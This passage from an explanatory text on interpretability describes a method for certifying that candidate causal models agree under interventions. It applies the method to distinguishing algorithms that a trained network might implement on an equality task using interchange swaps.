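### Where do the remaining candidates agree?

If several algorithms remain, we may still be able to say exactly what they have in common. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with causal models that agree on all ordinary observations. The researchers look for an intervention on which the models disagree, carry it out on the real system and discard every model whose prediction was wrong. They repeat this until no permitted intervention separates the remaining models.

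If the true model was in the original set, all the remaining models now agree with the real system on every permitted intervention, so we can choose any of them. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that no method using only ordinary observations can guarantee this when the models differ on situations that never arise in those observations.

In their experiments with images of coloured digits, ink colour was related to digit size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind, but their predictions differed from shape-based labels on 26% of edits to a single digit. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify how a network would respond to the permitted edits.

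Suppose the candidates on the equality task are the both-relations, left-relation and first-object algorithms, all assigned to the same dimensions of one layer. Under the earlier swap from (A, A, C, C) into (B, B, C, D), the first two algorithms answer False and the first-object algorithm answers True. If the network answers False, we can rule out the first-object algorithm. The other two agree on every swap of these dimensions, so we can stop testing without choosing between them. If one of them exactly describes the network, their shared answer is guaranteed to match the network's on every such swap into this base.

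That condition is hard to meet, because most of the first-layer fits in the trained networks weren't exact. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that certificates could fail without warning when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. They checked the certificates with twenty more interventions chosen at random, which caught 69% of the invalid ones.

The layer with a backup copy of each equality shows why such checks are worthwhile. All single swaps agree with the both-relations algorithm, but a quarter of random double swaps fail. If we considered only algorithms without backups, we could therefore accept the both-relations algorithm for double swaps without testing any. If we then tested twenty random double swaps, the chance of missing the problem would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.
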